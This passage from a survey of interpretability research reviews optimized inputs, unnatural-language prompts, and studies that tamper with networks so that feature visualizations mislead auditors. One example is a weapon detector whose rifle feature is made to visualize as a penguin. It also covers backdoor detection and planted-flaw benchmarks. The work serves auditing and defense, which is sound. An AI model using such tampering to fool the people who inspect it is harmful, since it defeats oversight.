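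Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can extract facts from unreadable text. They searched for strings from which two 7-billion-parameter models could reconstruct an original passage. Each search started from a "scrambled" version of the passage, with its words in random order among stray exclamation marks. They then asked other models ordinary questions about the strings they found. One set of passages described invented things, so models couldn't answer from memory, and the other contained 100 easy math problems.

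| Model | Facts: original | Facts: scrambled | Facts: optimized | Math: original | Math: scrambled | Math: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The larger Llama model was much better than the smaller one at interpreting the optimized strings. On the invented facts, its advantage was even greater with the scrambled text, so much of it probably came from a general skill at repairing damaged text. A more capable model can make sense of more strings that people struggle to read. This gives an optimizer more possible solutions that are unreadable, though it won't necessarily produce them.

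The strings keep many of the original words and numbers, so they are not a private language either. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original tokens from the search, the results were much worse. Their analysis suggests that models pick out the relevant words, ignore the rest, and use the question to work out how the words fit together. A patient person could probably do some of this too.

The study's title echoes the paper on non-robust features by Ilyas and colleagues, and one of its experiments resembles theirs. Duan and colleagues replaced the instructions in a set of 1,000 training examples with optimized strings and kept the normal answers. In a standard comparison, models trained on this set won 49.7% of the time on average against models trained on readable instructions. The strings evidently contained usable information, but the models also got a lot of information from the answers.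 On another benchmark, Llama 3 8B scored 55.7% after training with readable instructions, 54.7% with optimized ones and 51.6% with none. The strings made a bigger difference for Llama 3 70B, which scored 76.0%, 74.8% and 63.1%, respectively.

All the language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. The comparisons between model sizes measure accuracy, transfer or filler, not whether people find optimized prompts harder to read as models grow.

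### Models that combine text and images

When a model accepts images as well as text, an optimizer can adjust pixels again, and faint patterns can build up as they do in vision models. Plain searches with CLIP produced noise, but Direct Ascent Synthesis produced recognizable scenes.

Melamed and colleagues describe how Daras and Dimakis found that DALL·E 2, which generates images from text, sometimes puts garbled words in its pictures, and that using those words as a prompt can produce natural images. "Apoploe vesrreaitais", for example, produces birds. Raphaël Millière has suggested that this may result from how the model splits words into tokens, because the phrase resembles Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. If so, the prompt looks like nonsense to most people but contains fragments that an ornithologist might recognize.

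## Tests with known answers: tampered models and planted flaws

Nobody knows everything an ordinary network has learned, so researchers can rarely say whether a readable input gives the right explanation. They can avoid this problem by altering a network themselves. Some have tampered with networks to make them produce false visualizations, and others have planted flaws and tested whether people could find them from optimized images.

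### Pictures unrelated to what a unit does

Geirhos and colleagues got GoogLeNet to show the Mona Lisa by adding what they call a fooling circuit. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D responds to donuts. The researchers train a small classifier, E, to tell photographs from the images that arise during a visualization. This is easy because the search never produces anything much like a photograph. A new unit, A, then switches between the other two:

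A(x) = F(x) if E classifies x as a photograph, and D(x) otherwise

Visualizing unit A produces an image of a donut, but when shown photographs, the unit responds to feathers and ignores donuts. To make the visualization show the Mona Lisa, the researchers replaced unit D with a unit whose filter contained the picture. Tampering with every unit in the last layer lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

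Another way to tamper with a model needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 extra units that stay inactive at any activation level a photograph can produce. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and the model's accuracy did not change.

Anyone who inspects the network's design can find these added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, instead produced false visualizations by retraining the existing weights. Their training changes how a unit responds to the unnatural images that a search passes through, and penalizes changes in how the network responds to photographs. After this training, a ResNet-50's visualization of "wolf spider" had the eyes and fur of a Dalmatian, and the network's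 accuracy fell by one percentage point.

Larger networks were easier to tamper with. Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 versions of a VGG network on CIFAR-10, with four depths and four widths, and tried to make the optimized image for the "cat" unit show a goldfish. After tampering, accuracy fell by about 51 points in the smallest version and about 2 in the largest, which also reproduced the goldfish more closely. A larger network probably has more room to store an unrelated picture without disturbing anything else. As with the deliberately misleading prompts for GPT-2, this trend shows how easily someone can fake an explanation but doesn't tell us how often ordinary training produces a false one.

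### Whether visualizations and photographs take the same path

The fooling circuit works because photographs and synthetic images pass through different units. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a GoogLeNet that nobody has tampered with. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation S between the activations that two images produce, and scaled it as follows:

score = [ S(visualization, photograph of its class) − S(photographs of different classes) ] / [ S(photographs of one class) − S(photographs of different classes) ]

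A score of 1 means that the visualization of "cat" activates a layer the way another photograph of a cat would. A score of 0 means that it activates the layer no more like a cat photograph than a pizza photograph does. The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

Some difference is harmless, since a visualization can have strange colors and still show the right object. But scores were also low in layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects, and a good visualization of a cat should affect those layers much as a photograph of a cat does. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They tested only Olah's method on the class outputs of one network. The photographs with exaggerated features described earlier did much better on a similar comparison,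 though they had the advantage of starting from real photographs.

### What a maximum can't reveal

Even a perfect search would be limited, because it finds only the input that activates a unit most. For example, two units might both depend on how much sky a picture contains (s) and how clearly it shows wings (w), each measured from 0 to 1.

f = 0.9 · s + 0.1 · w

g = 0.1 · s + 0.9 · w

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when s and w are both 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0. A perfect visualization therefore shows wings against the sky for either unit. Yet for a picture of an empty sky, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. Someone who has only the visualizations can't tell whether a unit's activation for that picture will be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

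Geirhos and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Suppose someone knows the inputs that give a unit's highest and lowest activations, and both values. If they guess that the activation for any other input is halfway between the two values, they will be wrong by at most half the range. For an arbitrary neural network, no way of interpreting the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error, because another network always exists with the same two extremes and very different behavior in between. A better guarantee requires strong knowledge about the function, for example that it is a linear function of one variable.

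Knowing that the activation changes slowly can help with the easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1 and changes by at most L per unit of distance, it stays above 0.5 for every image within 0.5/L of the image that maximizes it. Adversarial training reduces L by making networks smoother, but the proof doesn't show that any real network is smooth enough for this to matter.

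These results show that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable, though they may still be useful. The results are consistent with the matching task, where synthetic images helped people with extreme photographs but hardly at all with less extreme ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network and form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### Telling abnormal networks from normal ones

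An auditor might only want to know whether something is wrong. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this with 24 abnormal ResNet-50s and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting weights. One of the methods they tested, called a caricature, optimizes an image x′ to exaggerate what a layer detects in a photograph x:

maximize φ(x′) · φ(x)

where φ lists the layer's activations. They then divided the average distance between a network's caricatures and the normal networks' by the average distance among the normal networks. A network counted as detected if its score was higher than that of every normal network. A computer measured the distances, so the test didn't depend on whether people could read the images.

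Caricatures detected all six networks with backdoors, which gave wrong answers when certain pixels changed. They also detected every adversarially trained network, even one trained against attacks of length 0.01. But they detected only one of four networks that had learned to use a class number printed in the corner of training images. They missed all three networks trained without one of the classes, as well as a network trained on photographs with blurred faces.

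Detecting an abnormal network also doesn't reveal which inputs it mishandles. Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the caricatures were more unusual for photographs that contained the backdoor's trigger. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, most layers scored between 40 and 70, while the deepest layer they tested scored 69 to 93.

### Twelve planted flaws

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify the flaw itself. The researchers retrained a ResNet50 so that 12 triggers led to wrong labels. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole photograph, such as elephant skin for "ice cream". The other four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork for "cicada". Retraining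 lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 points.

The researchers used nine methods to make ten images for each flaw. A hundred people judged each method's images, choosing the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average result for each type of trigger.

| Method | Pasted pictures | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
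| Olah's method, class output | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Olah's method, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Drawing network, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Drawing network, class output | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Generator, adjusted input | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
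| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

TABOR was an existing method for reconstructing triggers. The drawing network is a small network that produces the image, and the search adjusts this network instead of the pixels. An adversarial patch is a small picture optimized to change the label the tested model gives to any photograph containing it. The two generator methods make such patches with an image generator. SNAFUE starts from these synthetic patches, finds real pictures that activate the tested model in a similar way, pastes them into other photographs, and keeps the pictures that fool the model best.

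The table gives some support for strong priors. People were right 12% of the time with Olah's method and 37% with the drawing network, though both visualized the same class outputs of the same ResNet50. The ResNet50 had learned the flaws in both cases, so Olah's method failed because of its search. The methods that used an image generator did better still. However, Casper and colleagues chose triggers that most people would recognize, which favors methods that draw recognizable things.

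Readable images could also mislead people. With the drawing network aimed at class outputs, nobody identified elephant skin or wood grain, and only 1% identified a strawberry. Random guessing would have been right about 12% of the time, so something in the images must have led people to other answers. The images might still be right about the class, since a picture of what usually makes the network answer "goose" need not include the strawberry that also triggers that answer. Results for a single flaw also varied widely, with 98% of people identifying the fork using one generator method and 1% using the other.

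CLIP was a poor substitute for people. On the same test, its average confidence in the correct answer ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the method. A person might still recognize what an optimized image shows when CLIP can't.

Casper and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, because networks tend to learn the planted ones as unusually strong associations. All the results come from one ResNet50, so they provide no evidence about whether flaws become harder to find in larger networks.

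### The competition that followed

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used the same network. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record on the 12 known flaws and to find four more that the organizers had kept secret. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* predicted that strong priors would help because the triggers were things people could recognize. The rankings are from MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

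| Entry | Approach | Place, known flaws | Secret flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | retrained image generator | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | patch described by CLIP, then redrawn by a diffusion model | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | lists of words, no images | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | feature visualization with a weak prior | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | not ranked | 1 of 4 |

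Both entrants who found all four secret flaws compared the flawed network with a normal one. Nicolson listed the words to which the flawed network was more sensitive than a standard ImageNet network, without synthesizing any images. Yun and colleagues looked for differences in which classes the two networks confused. Comparing the networks may have helped as much as the quality of the images.

Moore and colleagues produced the most realistic images, but they guessed that a basket made the network answer "drum" when it was actually a carrot. Tagade and Rumbelow used a weak prior to avoid adding content of their own. They found that maximizing a class output tended to bring out the strong features learned in normal training and hide the planted one, so they switched to a different objective, which didn't completely solve the problem.

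Nguyen guessed that the secret trigger for "punching bag" was boxing gloves, but it was a potted plant. The guess counted as wrong, though a network could easily learn to associate boxing gloves with punching bags from ordinary photographs. A benchmark with one correct answer per flaw can therefore penalize an explanation that is true of the network.

No method in either study reliably revealed the style triggers. The images may have failed to capture the styles, or people may have been unable to recognize them.

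### When photographs are enough

The human experiments showed that natural exemplars are usually better for illustrating a unit's typical behavior. But if no photograph in an auditor's collection contains a smiley emoji, the auditor can't discover by searching it that the emoji produces the label "bullfrog". SNAFUE is a compromise because it combines natural pictures in new ways.

Cardoso and colleagues point out that running a language model on a large text collection is efficient if the results serve thousands of features at once. But a researcher who wants to study one new direction, or several features together, would have to repeat the whole search. Optimizing a text with their method takes about 80 seconds on one graphics card. They also optimized single texts for two features at a time. For a feature that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, their method produced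 a text containing "Stark magnet", which few collections are likely to include.

### Sparse autoencoder features as targets

Researchers studying large models now often explain sparse autoencoder features instead of single units. An image or text optimized for such a feature is evidence about both the model and the autoencoder, which reconstructs the model's activations only approximately.

Many researchers illustrate these features in vision models with photographs. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people annotated about 6,600 features from all layers of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. Each illustration marked the patch of a photograph where the feature was most active, which made even early features understandable. In a blind comparison, 16 non-experts rated features more interpretable than single units in every layer. Sparse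 autoencoders did not consistently improve the automated matching score, but rating whether a pattern is visible is an easier test than predicting activations.

The paper also measured faithfulness without any optimized images. It kept only the features most important to a decision, replaced the others with typical values, and checked how much of the evidence for the chosen class remained. Averaged over different numbers of features, 94% remained for the supervised transformer, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. When single units were used instead of features, the figures were 61%, 43% and 32%. The researchers had to correct the transformers' noisy gradients to get these results. Without the correction, the figure for CLIP's features fell from 82% to 52%, so at least some of the noise in these gradients obscures how the model makes decisions.

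*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a feature as a hypothesis about the model that researchers can test, and illustrates it with similar examples from real images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) criticizes explanations based on the photographs that most activate a feature, because they show only correlations. Its method activates the feature directly inside the vision model and has a connected language model describe the result. This provides causal evidence, as an optimized image does, without a search through pixels.

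### Checks in an audit

Recent work on optimized inputs in audits mostly tests them on models that researchers have altered, not on products in use. *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that optimize text inputs to language models. Its tasks include activating sparse autoencoder features and studying models with planted backdoors.

Bareeva and colleagues describe how an audit could fail. They built a weapon detector on a large CLIP model and trained it to label assault rifles as harmless. Before they tampered with the CLIP model, a visualization of its rifle feature showed a rifle, so an auditor who saw that this feature counted toward "harmless" would have found the flaw. After the tampering, the visualization showed a penguin, although the feature still identified rifles perfectly and the detector still recognized 98% of other weapons.

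Checking photographs exposed the deception. Of the 100 photographs that activated the feature most, about 91 were the same before and after tampering, and none showed a penguin. This check works only if the auditor's collection includes photographs of rifles. Developers might also tamper with this evidence, since Nanfack and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) that retraining can change which natural images activate a unit most.

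Comparing activation paths can also help detect unfaithful images, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test doesn't prove an image is faithful. The competition showed that a normal model of the same design is useful for comparison, but an auditor may not have one for a large commercial model. An earlier version of the model could serve as a substitute if it lacks the flaw.

The most direct check is to turn the image into a prediction about new inputs. If a visualization of "cicada" contains forks, the auditor can add forks to ordinary photographs and count how often the label changes. This check is harder to fake, because tampering that preserves the model's behavior also preserves the experiment's results. For the weapon detector, a prediction based on the penguin image would have failed. The auditor would have learned not to trust the visualization, but not that the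 feature detected rifles.
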